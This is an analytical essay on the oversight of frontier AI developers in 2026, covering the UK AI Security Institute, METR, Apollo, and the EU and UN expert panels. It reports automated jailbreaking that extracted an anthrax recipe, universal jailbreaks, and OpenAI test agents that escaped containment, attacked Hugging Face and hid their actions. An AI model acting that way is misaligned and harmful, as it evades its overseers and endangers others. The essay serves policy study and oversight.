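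OpenAI disputes this. It said that a thorough investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that there had been a "significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". It also said that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and that it was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes (Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*). Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, recounts that the Wall Street Journal's sources said OpenAI believed the three had shared confidential information with an outside safety organisation.

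The two accounts may partly describe the same events. OpenAI may have seen a breach of its confidentiality rules in what Korbak considered a normal part of working with METR. A company is entitled to such rules, and dismissal might be justified if an employee gave an evaluator secrets that had no bearing on safety. But OpenAI has not publicly said what information was involved, so outsiders cannot judge whether the three broke a reasonable rule or merely annoyed their managers.

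The dismissals could make other employees less willing to talk to evaluators, whichever account is right. Staff know that three colleagues lost their jobs and that two of them attributed this to their contact with outsiders. An employee who is unsure whether a fact is confidential now has a strong reason to leave it out. Evaluators might not notice, because they cannot tell whether an employee is withholding a problem or has none to report. Apollo's terms may add to the difficulty, since OpenAI authorises the employees Apollo may talk to and could often guess who had prompted an awkward question.

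In a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership, including its Safety and Security Committee, the three asked the company to keep working with outside researchers and to protect open discussion between those researchers and its staff. They feared OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, and in November it signed an agreement with METR that was narrower than METR had wanted.

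METR had proposed in October that developers let evaluators interview staff in private. Private interviews would help only if employees were also confident of keeping their jobs. The signatories of the September letter asked for evaluators to be protected from retaliation over unwelcome findings, but not for the same protection for employees who talk to them, even though those employees have more to lose.

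## The UK AI Security Institute and its letter to the Prime Minister

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government, so its scientists can report what they find when testing models directly to ministers. Like METR and Apollo, which examine developers' evidence from outside government, AISI depends on developers for access.

The institute grew out of a meeting at 10 Downing Street in 2023 between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak recalled in The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) that the pace of development surprised even them. He announced the institute that November.

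### A directorate with its own scientists

The AI Security Institute describes itself as a directorate of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so it is not a separate legal entity. Its staff are civil servants, who may not disclose official information without authorisation.

About 100 people work at the AI Security Institute (AISI), many of them from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies, and the government has backed it with £360 million, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Unlike most departmental chief scientific advisers, AISI's staff produce much of their own evidence. In one test, four of them tried to get instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot. It refused when they asked directly, so they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a list of materials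 and a step-by-step recipe. The same team got hacking tips from the newest ChatGPT in about six hours. AISI tells developers about such weaknesses, and the developers try to fix them and report back.

Developers benefit from this arrangement because few outside testers are as skilled as AISI, and AISI keeps the dangerous details private. That may explain why the voluntary system has worked as well as it has.

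Ministers define AISI's job and can redefine it without asking Parliament. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute and said that its staff were not looking into freedom of speech or deciding what counted as bias. "They are not politicians – nor should they be," he said (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*). In April 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, likewise told Parliament that AISI's role was to build an evidence base on the risks and inform government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

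### What AISI publishes

The AI Security Institute (AISI) published its most substantial public document, the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, in December 2025, based on two years of testing. It found that the best models' success rate on apprentice-level hacking tasks had risen from under 9% in 2023 to around 50%. The length of some hacking tasks that models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. AISI also measured how long its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a general way round a model's safety rules. This rose from minutes to several hours between model generations, but the testers could still get past every system's safeguards in some way.

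The report was "not intended to make policy recommendations", according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. In Pielke's terms, this is safer than stealth advocacy but falls short of honest brokerage, since the report sets out no options. The department described the improvement in safeguards as "huge strides", but could instead have led with the fact that every safeguard had failed.

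Readers learn much less about particular companies. By January 2026 AISI had published detailed evaluations of only two named models, OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute*. It had also evaluated 22 unnamed models in an exercise with 1.8 million attempts to break their safeguards. Anonymity presumably helps keep developers cooperative, but it also means that a hospital or bank choosing between two of those models cannot use the results, and that developers do not lose customers because of them.

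AISI named more models later in 2026. It released findings on Anthropic's Mythos six days after the company announced the model in April, and security experts widely cited those findings. It also found that two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so AISI can test one without the developer's permission.

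The AI Security Institute (AISI) says it cannot publish the full scope of its methods and research objectives because the work is sensitive. Some of that secrecy is necessary, as the anthrax exercise shows. But no law gives AISI's directors a right to publish over a minister's objection. No case of a minister suppressing a finding has become public, which is mildly reassuring, though directors bound by civil service confidentiality would be unlikely to reveal one.

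AISI has also been slow to answer Parliament. In September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, that its July request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. AISI then offered a date when the MPs would be away. The committee said the meeting was central to gathering evidence for its inquiry. The delay may have had an ordinary explanation, such as a busy summer, but AISI has more reason to meet MPs when they ask because it cannot publish everything.

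### The missing model

Rowe reports in *MPs on AI* that in 2024 the institute could not get some developers' models for the pre-release tests that were meant to be a focus of its work. Its position looked much stronger by April 2026, when it was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos for safety testing.

AISI did not get the same access to the next version. In September the Financial Times reported that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. According to The Indian Express, AISI said in a letter published that month that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. The White House had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them.

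If those reports are right, Anthropic may have been complying with the US government and had no dispute with AISI. AISI's testers did get access to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. Either the White House made its request after that, or the two companies responded to it differently.

When the Liberal Democrat leader, Ed Davey, asked in the Commons about the Financial Times report, Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, replied that AI posed risks to national security but could also help to keep the country safer. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said AISI continued to work closely with Anthropic and had tested Astra the week before (LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*). Neither answer addressed Mythos 5.1. AISI's letter was more informative, and the institute deserves credit for putting the refusal on record.

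In October Narayan announced that AISI was testing "the latest generation of models", including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He did not name the others, so it was unclear from the announcement whether AISI had received Mythos 5.1. He acknowledged the underlying weakness, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The American testing body, CAISSI, has a budget of about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's, according to the Associated Press report that WSOC-TV carried, and it has lost directors and stopped publishing its research. But most of the leading developers are American companies, and the US government can put pressure on them that the British government cannot. AISI has the scientists and the money, but spending more on it would not give Britain as much say as Washington has over who sees the models.

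### What the letter claimed

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, signed a four-page letter to Burnham dated 29 November 2026, which the government published the next day. In it, AISI went well beyond the trends report, which measured what models could do, by judging where the technology was heading.

The directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was accelerating. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable ones with little or no human involvement, "has come a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. The directors said existing safety techniques had "significant limitations" and there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate" for much more capable systems. They concluded that, on the current course,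 AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it.

Partial automation is dangerous even if AI systems cannot improve themselves unaided, according to Inc. Russia's summary of the argument. If AI writes more code and runs more experiments than people can check, companies will have to give the checking to other AI systems, and mistakes that those systems miss may affect the next generation of models. This seems to me the strongest part of the letter because it requires only that companies produce work faster than they can check it, which can happen in any organisation.

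AISI also warned that signs of recursive self-improvement might appear only once it had begun, according to UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. This is a reason to prepare early, but it also makes the warning hard to test. If no signs appear for two years, AISI could have been wrong, or the signs could still appear later.

The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI could outpace control, and they were also highly uncertain how far the automation of research would go. They wrote that it might be slowed by a shortage of computing power, a lack of new training data, and the inability of AI models to interpret ambiguous results by themselves. Naming these factors helps readers who cannot see the evidence know what to watch.

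The central sentence, which Burnham read to MPs, is much less useful. "Could" covers a 5% chance as easily as a 60% chance, and a prime minister might reasonably respond to them differently. The Huawei board's "limited assurance" has the same fault. AISI had a fair reason for caution, because a number from a government body would have made headlines and might have looked more scientific than it was. But it could have given a rough probability, as Paul Christiano did when he joined OpenAI's safety committee, perhaps with the range of opinion among its senior scientists.

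### Whose evidence it was

AISI based the letter on three years of its own research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent research organisations. The figures for AI's role in research came from the companies:

- At Anthropic, Claude did most of the work on 26% of research tasks in August 2026, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the company's research work involved AI substantially. Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of new models.
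- At OpenAI, the average researcher managed AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day at the start of the year.
- In September, the work of OpenAI's agents would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, leaving out share awards, at the prices the company charges customers.

The trend is striking, but these numbers mostly measure how much the companies use AI, and only indirectly how much faster their research is going. Six days' worth of an agent's effort counts the same whether it goes into a bad idea or leads to a breakthrough. The cost comparison depends on prices that OpenAI sets. The directors acknowledged that much of the data came from developers' internal assessments.

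AISI has better evidence on hacking. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, AISI found that by February the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling in under five months, and that the strongest models released since then were improving even faster. Doubling every five months would increase the length more than fivefold in a year, compared with almost threefold at the earlier rate of doubling every eight months. AISI made these measurements itself, so nobody has to rely on a company's claims, but a model that is good at hacking is not necessarily good at designing its successor.

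AISI's own measurements concern how capable models are becoming, while its most alarming claim, about AI building AI, relies heavily on what developers chose to share. The directors could hardly have avoided this, because nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI can count the tasks their agents do, and AISI cannot require either company to open its records. Anyone trying to check AISI's conclusion would lack some of the evidence, as readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic do.

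The letter is therefore useful to the public mainly as an informed opinion. Anthropic had already announced the 26% figure in September. The letter added the judgement of scientists who had tested models before release and seen some evidence that other people had not. They thought the companies' account was plausible enough to present to the Prime Minister. It is not known whether AISI's scientists were unanimous. An appendix on the range of opinion, like Angela McLean's in 2023, would have helped clarify this.

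### What Burnham did with it

Burnham had good reason to ask for the letter to be published, because it supported a new AI policy he was announcing that afternoon. He read passages from the letter to the Liaison Committee, which is made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees.

The advice was probably not the only reason Burnham acted. A cyberattack had forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline the week before, and he told MPs that its speed and nature indicated the attackers had used AI. He had also spoken to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind on the Saturday, the day before the date on AISI's letter. AISI may well have briefed him earlier, since 10 Downing Street mentioned conversations with the institute "over recent days".

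Burnham was fairly careful with the advice and, unlike ministers in the BSE affair, kept the caveat. According to LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules*, he read out both passages in which the directors said they were highly uncertain, and added that AI could be a major force for good. But he also said in his own words, without qualification, that the world was "approaching a dangerous tipping point", and news reports led with that phrase.

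He proposed four principles for an international agreement. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should serve the public and be kept out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes that the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will lead in 2027, will adopt these principles as a "Manchester Compact". IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'* dates the leaders' summit to 27 and 28 November 2027, almost exactly a year after the letter.

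Much of what Burnham announced had yet to happen:

| | Decided or done by 30 November 2026 | Promised |
|---|---|---|
| Government | A Cabinet committee on AI, with Burnham in the chair | |
| Developers | Calls to Amodei and Hassabis, and a request that companies be transparent | A call to Sam Altman of OpenAI |
| AISI | A share of £500 million in the Budget, which also covers cyber defences and protection for schools, hospitals and councils | Details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami |
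| Cyber security | An investigation of the attack and a review of every department's defences | A national action plan on 9 December, and a bill with tougher rules for essential services |
| Abroad | Four principles for negotiation | The Manchester Compact |

Nothing in either column obliges a developer to show AISI a model. Burnham asked the companies to be responsible and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation. The standards AISI is drafting, on monitoring advanced models, openness about automated research and managing risk, are also voluntary, so a developer could ignore them. They may still be worth having, because each developer now decides for itself how much danger is acceptable, and outsiders often cannot check whether it keeps to its own limit.

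Burnham said that the world could not wait until the summit to act. If the directors were right that automated research might speed up AI considerably in 2027, an agreement in late November of that year would come after much of the change it was meant to govern.

### How people responded

Few of the published responses disputed AISI's analysis. Most of the criticism was that Burnham had taken too long or asked for too little. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* cited an UnHerd piece in which Tom Ough wrote that it had taken the cyberattack and the letter to get the prime minister "truly exercised" about AI, and that the delay reflected poorly on him. The Financial Times wrote that AI had seemed largely peripheral to Burnham when he took office, and that his promise to take personal charge was a significant shift.

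Stuart Harvey, chief executive of the software company Datactic, told ITPro that AI companies were unlikely to let the world "see under the hood" voluntarily, and that Britain should consider making transparency a condition of operating there. His suggestion addresses the weakest point in Burnham's plan, but it is harder to carry out than it sounds, because a company that objected could withdraw its products from Britain, and British businesses that relied on them would suffer first.

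The most detailed criticism came 12 days before the letter, in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The MPs praised AISI's work but listed ten gaps in the country's protection, including the lack of any legal power to see models, verify developers' safety claims or stop a dangerous release. They pointed out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that companies will give access, disclose incidents or act when AISI's assessment differs from their own. Burnham's third principle, independent checking, would address one of those gaps if it became law, but he proposed it as a subject for international negotiation.

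The American president, Donald Trump, is a more serious obstacle to the Manchester Compact than any British critic. He wrote in September that a strong and smart president was the only guardrail AI needed. The compact would have little effect without the United States, where most of the leading developers are based.

On the day Burnham spoke, Amodei said that Anthropic would delay the next stage of its latest model's development by six weeks to make the model safer. Burnham had pressed him about the risks in a call two days earlier, though there is no evidence that the call caused the delay.

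### Advisers close to ministers and companies

Some of AISI's scientists work very closely with politicians. In May 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and an AI adviser to Keir Starmer, Burnham's predecessor. That month, she told The Star that the speed of the technology compared with institutions such as governments kept her up at night.

Leung's two posts gave the prime minister an adviser who knew the test results first-hand and could explain how far to trust them, whereas a chief scientific adviser with no laboratory has to rely on someone else for that. But an official who helps form a policy has some reason to prefer evidence that supports it. Outsiders also cannot easily tell whether a finding influenced the prime minister or his interests influenced what AISI chose to test. None of this implies that Leung did anything wrong. Publishing her advice, or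 at least the questions Starmer's office put to AISI, would have made it easier to see that she had not.

The committee chair who objected to Matt Clifford chairing ARIA while working for Anthropic described his Anthropic job, in a letter published by UK Parliament, as a global lobbying role.

She was right to object, whatever his integrity. The chair of a public research funder learns which projects the government favours and meets the people who decide, and a lobbyist is paid to use that knowledge. Leaving ARIA would end the overlap, but he would still have what he learned as an adviser in Downing Street. Clifford did not run AISI, and there is no sign that he affected its findings. His move matters to AISI because its staff could follow the same path. AISI recruits from technology companies, which can offer its best people far more than a civil service salary. A scientist who hopes to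 work at Anthropic in two years has a reason to judge the company gently now. A waiting period before such moves would help, though it might put off the people AISI most needs to hire.

### Whether to make AISI independent by law

In January 2025 the government promised MPs that it would legislate to put the institute on a statutory footing, to strengthen its voluntary work with developers, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). Reports at the time suggested that a bill would turn the institute into an arm's-length body, a public body that ministers fund but do not manage day to day (Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*). That December, LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) criticised the government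 for still not having introduced a bill on advanced AI. Britain still had no legislative framework for advanced AI when the MPs reported in November 2026.

People who want a statute often want it both to protect AISI's independence from ministers and to let AISI compel developers to cooperate, but Parliament could grant either without the other.

The argument for making AISI independent is that its freedom now depends on ministers' goodwill. Kyle renamed it in a speech, and Burnham decided whether the public would see its letter. A statute could give the directors fixed terms and a right to publish, subject to security restrictions. That would also make AISI more useful abroad, because Burnham has offered its expertise to other countries, and some may hesitate to rely on officials who answer to a British minister.

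The main argument against independence is that AISI would lose some of its closeness to government. Its directors wrote to the prime minister on a Sunday and he read their words to Parliament the next day, which few arm's-length bodies could expect. The institute also works with the intelligence agencies, and the UK government argued when it set AISI up that only governments could run tests involving national security. I don't find the security argument very strong. The engineers who examined Huawei's code had British security clearance even though Huawei employed them, so staff at an arm's-length public body could surely get it too.

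Compelling developers is harder. The LabourList writer wanted AISI to become the regulator because it already has the technical expertise. But developers currently show AISI their weaknesses partly because it cannot punish them. The MPs proposed a separate regulator that could delay a release or suspend a service, with AISI supplying the technical evidence. Ministers would decide how much risk to accept, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*. This division is sensible, but developers would soon realise that whatever they told AISI might reach the regulator.

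No British law could have guaranteed access to Mythos 5.1. The MPs acknowledged that companies in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the strongest models. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in Britain, but that would not cover a model that a company used only in its own laboratories in California. If the US government forbade a developer to comply, the developer would have to disobey one government or the other to sell its model in Britain.

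A statute could at least require AISI to tell Parliament whenever a developer refused it a model, as the US nuclear safety board must tell Congress when the Energy Department refuses it information. The board's empty seats show that a government can evade even a good statute. But with this rule, MPs would not have had to learn about Mythos 5.1 from a newspaper, and Narayan would have found it harder to announce in October that testing was under way without naming the models left out.

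## The European Union and United Nations expert panels on AI

The European Union already has much of the legal power over AI developers that British MPs wanted for the UK. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to investigate companies that supply general-purpose AI models, order them to correct problems and fine them, as Soares explained in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The powers come from the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, which the Commission's AI Office enforces. The Scientific Panel, a group of 60 outside experts, advises the AI Office and can formally warn it about a model.

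The AI Office needs outside help. Its unit for evaluating the most advanced models had 36 staff just before enforcement of the AI Act began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. Matthieu Delescluse, who took over in January 2026, has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*.

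### How the Commission chose the experts

The European Commission invited applications to its scientific panel in June 2025 and announced the members on 1 June 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). Members serve as individuals for two years, and the Commission can renew their terms. Most work in universities, and the others come from public-sector organisations, independent research or civil society, according to the Commission.

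*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (European Commission, 2025) reserves at least four-fifths of the seats on the scientific panel for nationals of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Each of these countries should have between one and three members, if it has a qualified applicant and the panel as a whole covers the necessary subjects. Zenner (2025) writes in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* that national governments, which had to approve the regulation, pressed for the quotas. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, doubted that countries as small as Malta and Cyprus could each supply an expert on the newest models.

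Every EU country got a seat, and 49 of the 60 members come from the countries with quotas, one more than the minimum. The other 11 include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Miles Brundage, who led the work on *Frontier AI Auditing*. The quotas probably do little harm to routine advice, because the Commission can give each task to the three members who know most about it. They matter more for formal warnings, which need the votes of more than half the panel.

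The European Commission appoints and pays the members of the EU's scientific panel and receives their advice. It can dismiss members who break the rules on independence or confidentiality. *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025) adds a vaguer ground, that a member is "no longer capable of contributing effectively". The AI Act forbids members to take instructions from anyone (text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya). Their outside careers also give them some protection. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is a professor at the University of Cambridge and does not depend on the Commission for a living.

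Members receive a fee only for work that the AI Office has requested, so any warning they prepare on their own initiative is unpaid.

### How a qualified alert works

A qualified alert is a formal warning from the Scientific Panel to the AI Office about a general-purpose model. The procedure has five steps:

1. **Grounds.** The experts need reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the law's conditions for a model with "systemic risk". The law presumes that a model meets them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The Commission can also classify a smaller model this way because of its abilities or impact.
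2. **Drafting.** Members can start work on an alert at any time without the AI Office's permission. They must give their reasons, the relevant facts and the company's contact details.
3. **Vote.** At least 31 of the 60 members must support the alert.
4. **Decision.** The AI Office has two weeks to launch measures or close the alert. It can ask for more information first, and the two weeks do not start until it has a complete alert.
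5. **Measures.** The AI Office informs the AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can then demand documents, evaluate the model or require the company to reduce the risk. It can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal or recall. Three members of the panel advise the Commission on what to do.

An alert can also lead the Commission to classify a model as posing systemic risk. The model's developer must then assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

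Two weeks is quick compared with the 45 days the US energy secretary normally has just to answer a recommendation from the nuclear safety board. The experts can also act when they have reason to suspect a danger, without waiting for proof.

The procedure is much weaker if the AI Office decides not to act. The office must give the panel a reason when it refuses to request information from a company on the panel's behalf, but the regulation does not require it to give one when it closes an alert. The regulation also does not clearly require anyone to publish alerts. It provides for publishing the panel's opinions and recommendations, and the Commission's call for applicants lists alerts separately from both. The panel could therefore warn the AI Office about a model, the office could close the alert two weeks later, and the public might never hear about it. By contrast, the US energy secretary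 must reject a recommendation publicly. A short notice that the AI Office had received and closed an alert, with a general reason, would reveal few trade secrets.

The rules on opinions are better, but they have large exceptions. The panel's secretariat must publish opinions unless they would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or "strategic interests of the Union", which the regulation does not define. The AI Office runs the secretariat with the Commission's research centre, so the office that receives the advice helps decide what the public sees. Members may not reveal confidential information themselves, and nobody has to issue a redaction statement.

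The panel has more freedom to hold hearings. Three members can ask the chair to arrange a hearing with people outside the panel. The Commission must publish who took part and what the panel concluded.

### Getting documents from a company

The panel must go through the AI Office to get documents from a company. The rapporteur, the member in charge of a task, first needs a third of the panel, or 20 members, to agree. The rapporteur must then show the AI Office that the task is impossible without the documents and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office has two weeks to decide, taking trade secrets into account. If it agrees, it can prepare a formal request for the Commission to send to the company.

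A company that refuses to comply with the request risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). METR sees far more inside Anthropic than the panel is likely to see through such requests, but Anthropic could withdraw METR's invitation.

Only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task, normally two, may read what the company sends, and only for a limited time. This protects trade secrets, but an alert needs 31 votes, so at least 28 would have to come from members who had not read the documents behind it. Those members would be much like readers of METR's redacted study of Anthropic.

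The AI Office may also learn things a company has not chosen to tell it, because it runs an anonymous channel for people who work with providers of general-purpose models. An OpenAI employee who became afraid of talking to METR after the dismissals in October could use the channel, but the message would go to the AI Office, not the panel.

### The special meeting of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about incidents in which developers had lost control of their models. It also discussed recursive self-improvement and whether people can still monitor what models are doing. Henna Virkkunen, an executive vice-president of the Commission, took part.

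Members then contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. The AI Office asked the companies about every case in which a model had broken out of containment, including whether any had affected the EU and what the companies had changed as a result. Asking about every case was sensible, because a developer might otherwise discuss only the incidents that had already become public. The Commission's account does not mention whether the panel will see the answers.

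Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the investigation had also raised questions about whether the AI Act covers models that escape while a company is testing them. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during such a test. If the Act does not cover models at that stage, the AI Office may have to rely on companies' goodwill for answers about some of the most serious incidents so far.

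No qualified alert or opinion from the panel appears to have become public by the end of November. That is weak evidence about the panel's independence, because the AI Office was already questioning both companies without an alert. An alert would be more useful when the AI Office had missed a danger or did not want to act on it. The panel is also new; its members first met in person on 23 November, almost six months after their appointment, and were still deciding what their first work should cover.

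### Panel members who evaluate AI companies

The regulation bars members from working for an AI provider or having a contract with one that could affect their independence. The Commission's call for applicants was stricter and ruled out any contract with a provider from the date of application to the end of the term.

Several members have closer links to developers than these rules might suggest. Hjalmar Wijk works for METR and, after joining the panel, spent part of July and August at OpenAI's offices studying the Hugging Face attack. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, which agreed in November to test four of OpenAI's safety claims. Charlotte Stix was at Apollo in February 2026, according to the contributor list in the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

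None of them necessarily breaks the rule. The rule applies to individual members, whereas the developers made their agreements with METR and Apollo. But if OpenAI had Wijk sign a confidentiality agreement in his own name before he started work, he had a contract with an AI provider. The regulation leaves room to argue about whether such a contract could affect his independence, but the wording of the call does not.

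The declaration of interests covers employers more clearly. Members state on it whether they or the "research entity" they belong to have received support, financial or otherwise, in the past five years from an organisation with an interest in the panel's work. The free access to models that OpenAI gave METR for the investigation seems to count. Members must update their declarations when their circumstances change, so this support should appear on Wijk's. The Commission publishes the declarations but asks search engines not to list them.

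A member who declares an interest can stay on the panel. Commission officials decide whether the interest amounts to a conflict, and they can keep the member out of particular meetings, drafts or votes. *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* (2024), a letter from the Irish Council for Civil Liberties to the Commission, argued that this would not be enough. It said AI companies had invested so heavily in universities and think tanks that the Commission could not manage conflicts and would have to eliminate them. It added that an EU court had recently upheld a drug company's challenge because the experts involved had not been objectively impartial, and that AI companies could use the same argument against decisions that relied on the panel.

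Zenner took nearly the opposite view. He thought an effective panel had to include independent evaluators, because they have experience working outside the companies to uncover what models can do. He wrote that Europe had already had many groups of AI generalists, with mixed results.

Zenner is right that the panel would be much weaker without these people. Few scientists outside OpenAI know as much about the Hugging Face attack as Wijk does. But advisers can have conflicts of interest that don't involve money. METR needs OpenAI's consent for its next investigation, and that consent could be harder to get if one of METR's staff votes for an alert about OpenAI. Wijk may also have learned things at OpenAI that he cannot tell the panel, and he is not allowed to tell METR anything confidential that he learns on the panel.

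The two positions are easier to reconcile if the panel separates general work from decisions about one company. An evaluator on the panel can help design tests for every developer without much difficulty. When the subject is a company that has an agreement with the member's employer, the member could give evidence at a panel hearing but not vote. The Commission's November report does not mention anyone standing aside from the work on OpenAI and Anthropic.

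The Commission is also not neutral when it decides whether a connection with METR is a conflict of interest, because METR is one of its contractors. The Irish Times (2026) reported that the Commission had hired METR, among others, to help its regulators spot signs that AI models are evading human oversight.

Some EU governments want their own evaluators. In October, Hungary proposed a team of independent evaluators with security clearance, and before an EU summit on AI that autumn, Finland and Estonia called for an independent ability to assess the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*. A publicly funded team with a legal right to test models would depend much less on invitations to do so, but it would have to recruit from the same small group of specialists.

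### The UN's panel of 40

The United Nations panel has a wider membership and less power than the European Union's. In February 2026 the General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The American representative, Lauren Lovelace, called the panel "a significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Although the United States opposed it, two American professors sit on the panel, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026).

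UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates for the UN panel's 40 places. The members serve for three years and come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, according to Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington. The UN (2026) describes them as independent of any government, company or institution. In practice this means that they serve as individuals, because the UN, unlike the EU, does not bar company employees.

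The UN panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its appointment. The report covered topics including jobs, health care and human rights. According to UN News' *‘The science is here’*, the panel found no scientific guarantee that AI agents would follow instructions and no reliable method of keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Governments discussed the report in Geneva the following week, and a full version is due in 2027.

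The panel also publishes short briefs on particular subjects. The UN's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) summarises the panel's 21 September brief on the Hugging Face attack. The experts concluded that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, but they were more worried that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

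Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, said the conditions for losing control had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory". The victim was real, but the agents were in one of OpenAI's tests at the time, so the attack is less clear evidence about how agents behave in ordinary use. The experts were more careful in the brief, where they separated what had happened from what might happen with stronger agents and did not predict a severe loss of control. They also did not treat their uncertainty as a reason to think people would stay in control.

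The UN does not mention any power for its panel to demand documents, and a General Assembly resolution would not bind a private company anyway. The panel had plenty of information about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI and outside investigators published reports in August. If OpenAI and Hugging Face had both kept the attack secret, the panel would have had no way to find out about it.

The UN panel's breadth is still valuable. Many countries have no institute like AISI, and without the panel, their governments would have to rely on AI companies or the United States for an account of the risks. The panel has also avoided the complaint that developing countries made about the early IPCC, because it recruits from every region.

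The UN panel's broad membership makes secret evidence harder to share. A developer would be very reluctant to show its methods for getting past safeguards to 40 people from rival countries, and its government might forbid it. The panel also covers much more than safety, so only some of its members can be specialists in evaluating advanced models. It cannot make the United States consider its findings.

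### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is a regular review of the research on advanced AI and its risks. Governments commissioned it at the 2023 safety summit at Bletchley Park, and Bengio chairs it. The second edition came out in February 2026. More than 100 experts contributed, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations. The writers had full discretion over the contents and made no policy recommendations, so their role is close to that of Pielke's honest broker.

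The International AI Safety Report synthesises existing research, and its writers have no more power to obtain unpublished evidence than the UN panel has. AISI provides part of the secretariat and tests models before release, but a review of existing research has little room for AISI's confidential results. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta were among the companies that reviewed drafts. They could correct mistakes and perhaps volunteer information, but nothing obliged them to reveal a bad test result. Publishing their comments with the writers' replies, as the IPCC does with its reviewers' comments, would help readers see whether the companies had softened anything in the report.

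An annual review also becomes outdated quickly. In February, Bengio and colleagues reported that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. By July, the UN panel expected agents soon to complete tasks that take programmers days or weeks. Comparing reliable performance with a forecast, which is a looser standard, exaggerates the change, but a minister who read only the February report would have had a poor idea of where the technology was going.

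### Acting before the evidence is clear

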